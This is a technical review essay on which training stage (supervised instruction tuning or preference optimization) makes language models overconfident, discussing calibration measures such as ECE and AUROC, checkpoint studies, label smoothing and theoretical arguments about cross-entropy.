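# Which training stage makes language models overconfident: supervised instruction tuning or preference optimization?

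## The training stages, the measure and the question

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain for each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. The idea applies to language models because, at each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Anyone with access to the model's outputs can therefore find the probability of each answer it generates.

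After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, language models usually do well by this standard. Roughly 70 per cent of the answers they give a probability of 0.7 are right. The chat models built from them usually do worse, mostly because their probabilities are too high. This can defeat a common safeguard, which sends every answer below some confidence threshold to a human reviewer, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 can pass without review.

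A pretrained model goes through two or three more stages of training to become a chat model. Researchers disagree about which stage makes it overconfident, especially on tasks that the later training did not cover.

### From base model to chat model

Pretraining fits a network to a very large body of text by minimizing cross-entropy, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Researchers who want a short answer from one usually put a few solved examples before the question. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two in *The Alignment Paradox*: who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is.

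Supervised instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains the model on instructions paired with responses worth imitating. These datasets vary widely in size and origin. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of calibration across the training stages, used two of them. Alpaca has 52,000 pairs, which GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written seed tasks. OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, yielded 11,000 pairs. More recent mixes run to nearly a million.

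In preference optimization, people or another language model judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers first fit a reward model to these judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. A preference pair records which response was judged better, but not how often answers of that kind are correct.

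Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Developers often run this stage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states that the Qwen3 models finish with GRPO training.

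This order of training stages is now conventional. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, already compared base, SFT and PPO versions of the same models.

The names for the stages are less settled. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining. Zhu and colleagues use "alignment" for both SFT and RLHF. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use "preference alignment" to mean RLHF and DPO, yet they also list SFT as the first step of the usual RLHF recipe. So the claim that alignment makes models overconfident can be about different stages in different papers.

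### Reading a confidence off a model

A chat model can state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"), hedge, or decline to answer, and none of these has to match its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model may be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its words, or the reverse. The dispute over training stages is mainly about token-level confidence, the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer.

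For a multiple-choice question the answer is a letter, and the usual measure compares the letters only with each other. Xiao and colleagues define the confidence in option j as

p̂(j) = π(j | x) / [π(A | x) + π(B | x) + π(C | x) + π(D | x)],

where π(j | x) is the probability that the model gives to the letter j after the question x. Suppose a model puts 0.45 on A, 0.05 on the other three letters together, and the remaining 0.50 on tokens such as "The" that would open a sentence. Its confidence in A is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. The division removes the effect of the model's habits of phrasing, which would otherwise pass for doubt. It also hides how much probability went to the letters in the first place. Xie and colleagues apply the same normalization to class labels, and found that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the raw probability did on every model and task they tried.

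A short free answer, such as the name of a film director, has no fixed list of rivals to divide by. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but that number shrinks with every added token. Huang and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean over the T tokens of the answer:

p̄ = exp[(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

A model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the first token of a three-token name and 0.98 to each of the other two, because once a surname has begun there are few ways it can end. The product is 0.48 but the geometric mean is 0.78, so averaging turns something close to a coin toss into fairly high confidence. Full sentences can be distorted in the opposite direction, because ordinary function words have plausible substitutes, which lower the mean. An eleven-token sentence needs a joint probability of about 0.57 to reach a mean of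 0.95. A change in confidence between two checkpoints can therefore come partly from a change in answer length.

### Calibration error, and what it leaves out

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. One sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

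ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here N is the number of answers, Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence of that set. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6. If it gets seven of the first ten and six of the other ten right, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

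The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence and overconfidence both raise the ECE. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, the ECE would have risen to 0.20, even though the model would have been underconfident on those answers. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin; points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each of ten bins, and the two methods can give different ECE values for the same model. I would therefore be wary of small differences in ECE between papers; differences within one paper are safer to interpret.

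A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. As Xiao and colleagues note, a model that gives every option 25 per cent on four-option questions has an ECE of zero and is right a quarter of the time. Calibration depends on the level of the confidence numbers, while discrimination is whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, which depends only on their order. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. In the example of twenty answers, the AUROC is about 0.55. Lowering the 0.9s to 0.7 reduces the ECE from 0.10 to zero but doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. Raising the two confidence levels to 0.99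 and 0.95 instead increases the ECE to 0.32, again with the same AUROC.

Real models can also rank answers about equally well but differ in calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.820 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.833 for GLM-4 9B, but an ECE of 0.200 for Gemma and 0.025 for GLM. Evidence that a training stage preserved the ranking of answers is therefore not evidence that it preserved calibration.

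Huang and colleagues mostly use a simpler measure, the number of wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95. This count is directly relevant to the reviewer's problem, but it ignores answers below the threshold, and it can rise either because a model becomes more confident or because it gets more questions wrong.

All these measures depend on the test used. In this report, a task is unseen if the fine-tuning data did not target its questions or format. Training on a task's own questions and answers can teach a model how often it is right on that task, but good calibration there is little evidence of good calibration on other tasks. It is hard to verify that a task is unseen, because a dataset may contain several hundred thousand instructions and its name doesn't show whether they include, for example, multiple-choice science questions.

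### Where the question came from

Two brief passages in papers about other matters started the discussion. One of the papers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), came from Anthropic and examined whether language models can judge their own answers. Nearly all the experiments used base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, the large models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. But calibration was sensitive to format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

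They then drew the same curves for a chat model they had trained from these base models with RLHF, in what they called a quick experiment. Its calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature adjustment, which flattens all the probabilities by one common factor, largely corrected the curves on three evaluations. They found this encouraging but added that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways such an adjustment could not fix.

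A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) published the two plots that most later papers cite. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They group the answer options A to D by the probability the model gave them and show how often the options in each group were correct. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated, but writes under the plot for the post-trained model, "The post-training hurts calibration significantly." A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain this, because the base model averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0.

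Later authors have attributed the poor calibration in that second plot to different training stages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint the pair of plots as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues cite the second plot as the first observation of poor calibration in a preference-aligned model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration. The GPT-4 report cannot show which stage was responsible, because OpenAI withheld the training method. A passage on safety mentions that the company supplied additional SFT data alongside the reinforcement learning, so the second plot probably shows the joint effect of both stages.

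Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence on how each training stage affects calibration comes from open models, most with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

### Why the two ends are not enough

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model is easy, since developers often release both. Huang and colleagues compared five such pairs on 22,267 factual questions and found that the chat models made between 10 and 35 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. This is good evidence that something in the training between the two models harms calibration, but it does not show how much each stage contributes. SFT could account for all of such a rise or none of it, or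 it could have raised the error even further before a later stage partly reduced it.

Different training stages can have opposite effects on the same measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the alternatives, on two tests of social bias. On one of them, Winogender, with a basic prompt, the largest base model had an entropy of 0.735. The SFT model had 0.503, the PPO model 0.618, and a PPO model whose training also mixed in pretraining text had 0.737. A comparison of only the first and last figures would suggest that training had changed almost nothing. Entropy on a bias test is not calibration, so these results don't show which stage causes overconfidence.

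If the prompt changes along with the model, a comparison also measures the effect of the prompt. Chat models are designed for a template that marks the user's turn and the reply, and base models are not. Huang and colleagues counted 1,630 high-confidence errors when they gave the chat version of Mistral-7B its official template, and 864 when they gave it the question alone.

### Checkpoint sequences and same-start experiments

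One way to do better is to measure the model after every stage. A checkpoint sequence is the set of released models from one family, compared in the order in which the developers made them. The difference between neighbours then belongs to one stage, as that developer ran it. Three open families supply most of the material:

| Family | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
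| Zephyr | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | mistral-7b-sft-beta | zephyr-7b-beta | no such stage |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B SFT | OLMo 2 7B DPO | OLMo 2 7B Instruct |

Zephyr uses UltraChat-200k, a set of dialogues, for SFT and UltraFeedback, a set of AI preference judgements, for DPO. Tulu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and goes through SFT on a curated mix of about 940,000 examples, then preference tuning, then RLVR, in which programs mark each answer right or wrong. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, follows much the same recipe, and its pretraining data are also public. None of the three families includes a PPO-style RLHF checkpoint trained on human preferences, so on their own they can test the effect of DPO but not of that older method.

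Zhu and colleagues also built their own sequence of models by tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions and then running PPO on the tuned model, with GPT-4 judging which responses were better. Other comparisons cover only part of the training sequence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) states that systematic comparisons of RLHF models with their predecessors were lacking, and compares two SFT checkpoints, one from Llama 3 8B and one from Tulu 2, with their PPO and DPO successors. It leaves out the step from base model to SFT, and it studies confidence stated in words.

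No checkpoint sequence can isolate the effect of the training method, because the data and the order of training change along with it. Preference optimization always comes after SFT. If it adds little overconfidence, the method may be harmless, or SFT may already have raised the probabilities so high that they had little room to increase. If it adds a lot, the cause may be the preference data rather than the objective.

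A same-start experiment removes the problem of order by training several copies of one model on the same data, each with a different method. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using SFT, GRPO and DPO. Since the copies start out identical, differences between them come from the training that followed. Even with identical questions, however, the methods do not receive identical information, because SFT requires a target answer, DPO a pair of answers, and GRPO a score.

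Two features of this experiment limit how far its results apply to the usual pipeline. The training data covered all seven benchmarks used for testing, so the researchers did not test the models on any unseen task. The starting model had also already gone through reinforcement learning. The SFT arm therefore shows how supervised training affects a model that is already overconfident, whereas the usual pipeline applies SFT to a base model that is usually well calibrated.

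### Three answers

Zhu and colleagues argue that supervised instruction tuning causes most of the overconfidence and that subsequent RLHF adds little. Xiao and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, attribute it to preference optimization, whose objectives, in their view, concentrate probability on the preferred answer whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues find that every stage adds overconfidence, with high-confidence errors rising after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR.

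## The case that supervised instruction tuning does most of the damage

Several experiments show fairly directly that SFT alone can turn a well-calibrated base model into an overconfident one on unseen tasks. The stronger claim, that SFT does more harm than the preference optimization that follows it, has less support and rests mostly on a single comparison from 2023.

### The first stage-by-stage study

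Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, for three epochs (passes through the data) on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, after cutting the two datasets to the same size. For each dataset, they trained one copy by updating every weight and another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means learning about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

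They measured ECE on three tasks. The first was predicting the token at a random position in the Pile, a large collection of English text, as in pretraining. The second was predicting the first token of an entity's name in T-REx, a set of Wikipedia passages with marked entities. The third was MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised calibration error the most, while OpenAssistant raised it less. In nearly every run, the error grew with further epochs. Accuracy stayed roughly level, which suggests that the models became more confident rather than less capable. With LoRA, extra epochs often changed the error by only about 0.001. The paper plots these errors but doesn't list their values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

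In one exception, LLaMA-7B was better calibrated on MMLU after a single epoch on OpenAssistant than before any tuning, and a first epoch on Alpaca with LoRA had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions. Under full training on OpenAssistant, calibration error rose quickly in the later epochs. Brief SFT may therefore help the model handle the question format before further training makes it overconfident.

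The same team also tracked Pythia, a family of base models with public intermediate checkpoints, and found that longer pretraining generally improved calibration. Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain why more pretraining helps calibration while more SFT hurts it. Zhu and colleagues looked instead at the data, plotting the responses in each dataset by meaning. OpenAssistant's were spread fairly evenly, while Alpaca's sat in dense clumps, as one might expect of a dataset grown from so few seed tasks. They propose that less varied data does more harm. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two datasets also differ in authorship, tone and subject, and Zhu and colleagues describe the link as mostly intuition.

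In the last step, they ran PPO for three epochs on the model that had already been trained for three epochs on Alpaca, using preference judgements on responses to Alpaca's instructions. Calibration error did not rise significantly, and it did not grow as PPO continued. The result surprised them, and they concluded only that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been through SFT.

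Two features of the design weaken even that. To save computing, the team ran PPO with LoRA, which had kept calibration error nearly flat from epoch to epoch in their own SFT runs, so LoRA could also explain a flat line under PPO. The PPO run also began from a model that SFT on Alpaca had already damaged, which left less room for confidence to rise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SFT does harm but only weak evidence that PPO does not. A fairer test would have used the same method, either LoRA or full training, for both stages and started PPO from a lightly tuned model.

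### Training runs that stop after SFT

Some newer work that blames "instruction tuning" can't separate the two stages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. When both versions got the same plain prompt, the ECE was 0.131 higher on average for the chat models. The chat template added another 0.027, so it is a minor cause. But the developers of these models had also used preference optimization or reinforcement learning, so the 0.131 includes the effects of everything they did after pretraining.

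Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, isolated the effect of SFT more cleanly. They trained base models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families with SFT alone and tested them on MMLU. One of their tuning sets was the Tulu 3 SFT mix, so they were in effect applying the first step of the Tulu recipe to several base models. Calibration got worse, and no later stage could have been responsible.

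The choice of data mattered for two of the three models in their main comparison. Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.134 on MMLU after Alpaca, 0.096 after Tulu 3 and 0.071 after OpenHermes, a large general instruction set. Llama 3 8B had lower ECEs in the same order. These results fit the guess about diversity, since Alpaca is the smallest and most uniform of the three datasets. They also narrow it, because OpenHermes is synthetic too, so data can't be harmful merely for being machine-written. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit the guess, since its ECE was about 0.34 or 0.35 with all three datasets.

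MMLU is in English and multiple-choice questions are common in instruction data, so the task may not have been entirely new to the models. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned similar models on the same kinds of data but used tests further from that data. They chose GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 and offers up to ten options per question.

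On GlobalMMLU, SFT on OpenHermes raised the average ECE of Gemma 2 2B from 0.051 to 0.317 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.023 to 0.071. Accuracy rose much less, from 0.326 to 0.372 for Gemma and from 0.431 to 0.439 for Llama. In a closer look at Yoruba, which the team say was absent from the tuning data, they found that confidence rose while accuracy did not change. Yoruba is more likely to have been absent from OpenHermes than from Tulu 3, whose released mix includes some multilingual conversations from the Aya collection. Both datasets produced the same shift, so the result doesn't depend on whether Tulu 3 contains Yoruba.

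Results on MMLU-ProX were more mixed. SFT lowered the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and to 0.129 with Tulu 3. The base model was poorly calibrated on this test, and its accuracy rose from 0.238 to as much as 0.312 after SFT. This resembles the first epoch on OpenAssistant, where a little tuning seemed to fix a problem with the format. Llama 3.1 8B started with almost the same ECE, 0.143, and also gained accuracy, but SFT made its calibration slightly worse. Poor initial calibration is evidently not enough to predict an improvement.

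Results for Llama 3.1 8B hint that SFT may account for most of the calibration error that post-training adds. SFT alone raised the model's ECE by about 0.05 on GlobalMMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Meta's complete post-training raised it by about the same amount, from 0.066 to 0.118, on English MMLU under the plain prompt. The tests, prompts and tuning data all differ, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

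*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is the most direct challenge to this case. It reports that SFT made confidence scores worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in the other 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better. These counts use a prediction-rejection ratio, which, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. The models were also tested on the kind of task they had just trained on, such as translating English into Afrikaans or solving school mathematics problems. When the researchers looked at individual outputs, they found that SFT tended to make scores based on token probabilities overconfident. The paper is good evidence that SFT has no consistent effect on ranking, but SFT could still consistently raise confidence on unseen tasks.

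### Label smoothing as a test of the cause

If SFT causes the overconfidence, changing the SFT loss and nothing else should reduce it. Ordinary SFT treats the next token of the demonstration as the only right answer: the target is 1 for that token and 0 for every other, a pattern known as a one-hot target. Label smoothing takes a share β of the probability away from the demonstrated token y and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

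q(k) = (1 − β) · 1[k = y] + β / K.

Here 1[k = y] equals 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes −Σₖ q(k) ln p(k), where p(k) is the model's probability for token k.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's logit (raw score) for token k is p(k) − q(k). With β = 0, the derivative for the demonstrated token is p − 1, which is negative until p reaches 1, so every further pass over the same example raises the logit. With β = 0.1, training raises the logit only until p reaches about 0.9, and lowers it above that.

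Huang, Lu and Zeng trained each model with and without smoothing on the same data. These are the ECE values on MMLU, with ordinary SFT first and SFT with β = 0.1 second:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

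Accuracy on MMLU changed by about 0.01 at most. The error also fell in every run on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. However, the HellaSwag results appear to contain a copying mistake, because the figures for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are identical to three decimals in every column.

The multilingual study includes the base models in its table, so it shows how much of the damage smoothing prevented. These are average ECE values on GlobalMMLU:

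| Model | Tuning data | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

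Smoothing brought Gemma slightly below its original error and removed most of the increase in the other two.

This is causal evidence because the models start from the same point and only the target distribution changes, so any systematic difference in calibration must come from it. SFT was also the only training between the base model and the test, so smoothing could not have been compensating for another stage, even though anything that lowers confidence will help an overconfident model, whatever the cause. The experiment cannot rank the stages, because it contains no preference optimization. A model that leaves SFT with an ECE of 0.012 could still become badly overconfident during DPO.

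Smoothing must improve results on unseen questions through something less direct than holding confidence down to 0.9, perhaps a general limit on how far apart the logits drift during training. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so with β = 0.1 each wrong token gets a target of roughly 0.0000004. A model that matched the smoothed target exactly would still give the right letter more than two million times the probability of each of the other three. Because these tests compare the letters only with each other, its measured confidence would exceed 0.99999.

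Smoothing also helped much less in the smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of the model's predictions. The maximum norm of the logit vector grows with the square root of the model's hidden size, while a larger vocabulary spreads probability over more tokens. A small model with a large vocabulary would therefore be unable to concentrate its probability as sharply, leaving less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is small and has the largest vocabulary of the three but is by far the most overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to Gemma's cap on its logits, but a cap makes logits smaller, which by their own formula should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

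### Hard targets and answers the model already has

Researchers have not agreed on why SFT has this effect. *BaseCal* (2026) lists four explanations from the literature for overconfidence after post-training. Two, reward bias and preference collapse, concern preference optimization. The other two are overlap between the fine-tuning data and the pretraining data, and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

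The gradient suggests a partial explanation. One-hot targets do no harm in pretraining because the corpus is so large and varied that similar contexts lead to different next tokens, and the model does best by matching their frequencies. (The rival view's argument that cross-entropy favours calibration starts from this fact.) When the model is instead trained on a few thousand demonstrations for three epochs, most contexts occur with only one continuation, so it can keep lowering the loss by moving the probability of each target token towards 1. This would explain why the error grows with further epochs and why varied data helps.

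Another explanation is that some demonstrations go beyond what the model knows. Their writers, human or machine, answer from their own knowledge, seldom hedge, and don't know what the model being trained can answer. When a demonstration states a fact the model never learned, SFT trains the model to assign high probability to a claim it has no basis for. If this explanation is right, the harm should come mainly from these examples.

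*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The researchers sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. A question was "known" if the model's top answer was right with all ten prompts they tried, and "unknown" if the model never got it right, even in repeated sampling. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions, and tuned a copy of the model on each.

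Calibration got worse as the training set included more known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two tests outside the training data, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised the calibration error. During training on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85 per cent for right and wrong answers alike. During training on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 at step 600, against 0.77 for training on known questions. Similar patterns appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with both LoRA and full training.

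These results favour the explanation based on hard targets. When a model already picks the right answer, training can reduce the loss only by raising that answer's probability. Examples the model gets wrong work as corrections, because the loss is largest where it was most confident. Ordinary instruction data contains many questions that a modern base model can already answer, which would make overconfidence hard to avoid.

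This study is limited evidence about instruction tuning because Wang and colleagues started from versions of all these models that were already instruction-tuned. Earlier training had probably raised the models' confidence, and each run tuned a model on only one narrow task. Most of the answers were single letters, so the results don't show whether long, unhedged prose has a separate effect. Deleting a quarter of the known data improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so removing known questions isn't a dependable fix.

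Wang and colleagues got better results by applying label smoothing only to examples that the model already seemed to know and training on the rest as usual. After tuning on OpenBookQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.112 to 0.025 on that test. It fell from 0.234 to 0.148 on the psychology questions in MMLU, which are well outside the training task. Accuracy on other tasks suffered when they also similarly penalized confidence on unknown examples.

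Their figures also bear on forgetting, the usual explanation for why LoRA protects calibration. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary SFT left Llama 3 8B with an ECE of 0.165 under LoRA and 0.298 under full training. LoRA also came out ahead in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but here accuracy differed too, at 81.4 per cent with LoRA and only 66.8 per cent with full training. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, adding it to the accuracy gives an average confidence of about 98 per cent with LoRA and 97 per cent with full training. Full training therefore made the model wrong more often at about the same confidence, which is consistent with forgetting. In the 2023 study accuracy held roughly steady, so LoRA must have protected calibration there by restraining confidence itself.

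### Does SFT make a model's features less diverse?

Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a more theoretical explanation. They borrow a result from Oh and colleagues (2024), who studied the fine-tuning of models that combine images and text. It bounds the calibration error on data unlike the training data. Simplified, it says:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + d / σ_min(Σ) + other terms.

Here d is the number of features in the model's internal representation, Σ is the covariance matrix of those features after normalization, and σ_min is its smallest singular value. The other terms depend on the sample size and on how well a single model could fit both kinds of data.

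The middle term grows when features become redundant. For two normalized features with correlation r, the smallest singular value is 1 − r, so the term equals 2 / (1 − r). It is 2 when the features are uncorrelated and 20 when their correlation is 0.9. Earlier work found that fine-tuning can make features less diverse. From this, Huang, Lu and Zeng infer that SFT loosens the bound and so worsens calibration. They also argue that label smoothing encourages more varied features, which would explain why it helps.

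This argument has several gaps. A looser upper bound allows a larger error but does not show that the error grew. The derivation assumes, among other things, that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. It also covers calibration error in either direction, while the question here is about overconfidence. The experiments measured calibration but not the diversity of features in the tuned models.

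Others have since measured something close to it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the internal representations of Tulu 3.1, a later version of Tulu 3, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They recorded the representation of the last token for many input texts and computed the effective rank of the result:

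RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If nearly all of it lies along one direction, the effective rank is close to 1.

Effective rank rose steadily during SFT. By this measure, the features became more diverse, but the explanation depends on their becoming less diverse at this stage. In a simplified model that Li and colleagues analysed, a similar rise accompanied higher confidence on the most frequent classes, so greater diversity may even be linked to higher confidence. They suggest that the rise during SFT reflects memorization of particular instructions, which improves the fit to the tuning data but makes the model less robust elsewhere.

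This does not quite refute the feature-diversity explanation. Effective rank depends mostly on the directions that have a fair amount of variance, while the bound depends only on the weakest direction. A model could spread its variance over more directions while the variance in its weakest one fell almost to zero, which would raise effective rank but loosen the bound. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they did not measure calibration. Still, the best available measurement is evidence against the explanation. Effective rank rose during DPO as well, so it gives no reason to expect more overconfidence from SFT than from preference optimization.

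## The case that preference optimization does most of the damage

Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, which is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. RLHF and DPO have a different optimum, where the probability of a response can be far higher than the share of judges who prefer it. This is the main theoretical reason to blame preference optimization for overconfidence. The experimental evidence is weaker because few comparisons separate the effects of DPO from those of the SFT that came before it.

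### What cross-entropy rewards

Take a context that occurs many times in the training data, and suppose that one particular token comes next in a fraction q of those cases. If the model gives that token a probability p, and we group all other tokens together, the average loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is zero only at p = q, so any other probability gives a higher loss. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. If q is 0.6, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6. Mild overconfidence raises the loss only slightly, to 0.696 at p = 0.7, but extreme overconfidence raises it to 1.577 at p = 0.98.

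This argument covers single tokens, but an answer can run to many tokens and be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole answers by grouping them by meaning, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely group, and the model is right if the correct answer belongs to that group.

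If a model were right on only 60 per cent of the questions where this confidence is 70 per cent, it could lower its loss on those questions by reducing the probability of every string in the top group. Cross-entropy training should already have made such a simple improvement, so a model trained this way should not be overconfident in this way.

The adjustment multiplies the probability of each string in the top group by a factor e^τ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. On a question with confidence c, it changes the loss by

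ΔL = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − τ · 1[right],

where 1[right] is 1 if the top group is correct and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all questions with confidence c, the slope of this function at τ = 0 is confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a small negative τ lowers the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If confidence already equals accuracy, the slope is zero. Because the function is convex, no value of τ can then help.

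Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss on them, even when τ can differ between confidence levels. This condition, which they call local loss optimality, is weak because a model can meet it and still get most questions wrong.

Showing that a real model has the property takes two steps beyond the theorem, which have only partial theoretical support. The first is that pretraining finds all the improvements that are easy to learn. The second is that this improvement is easy to learn when a model can predict, before it writes its first token, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. To test the idea, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the question alone. On GSM8K, a set of school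 mathematics problems, calibration error was low where the adapters predicted well and higher where they did not.

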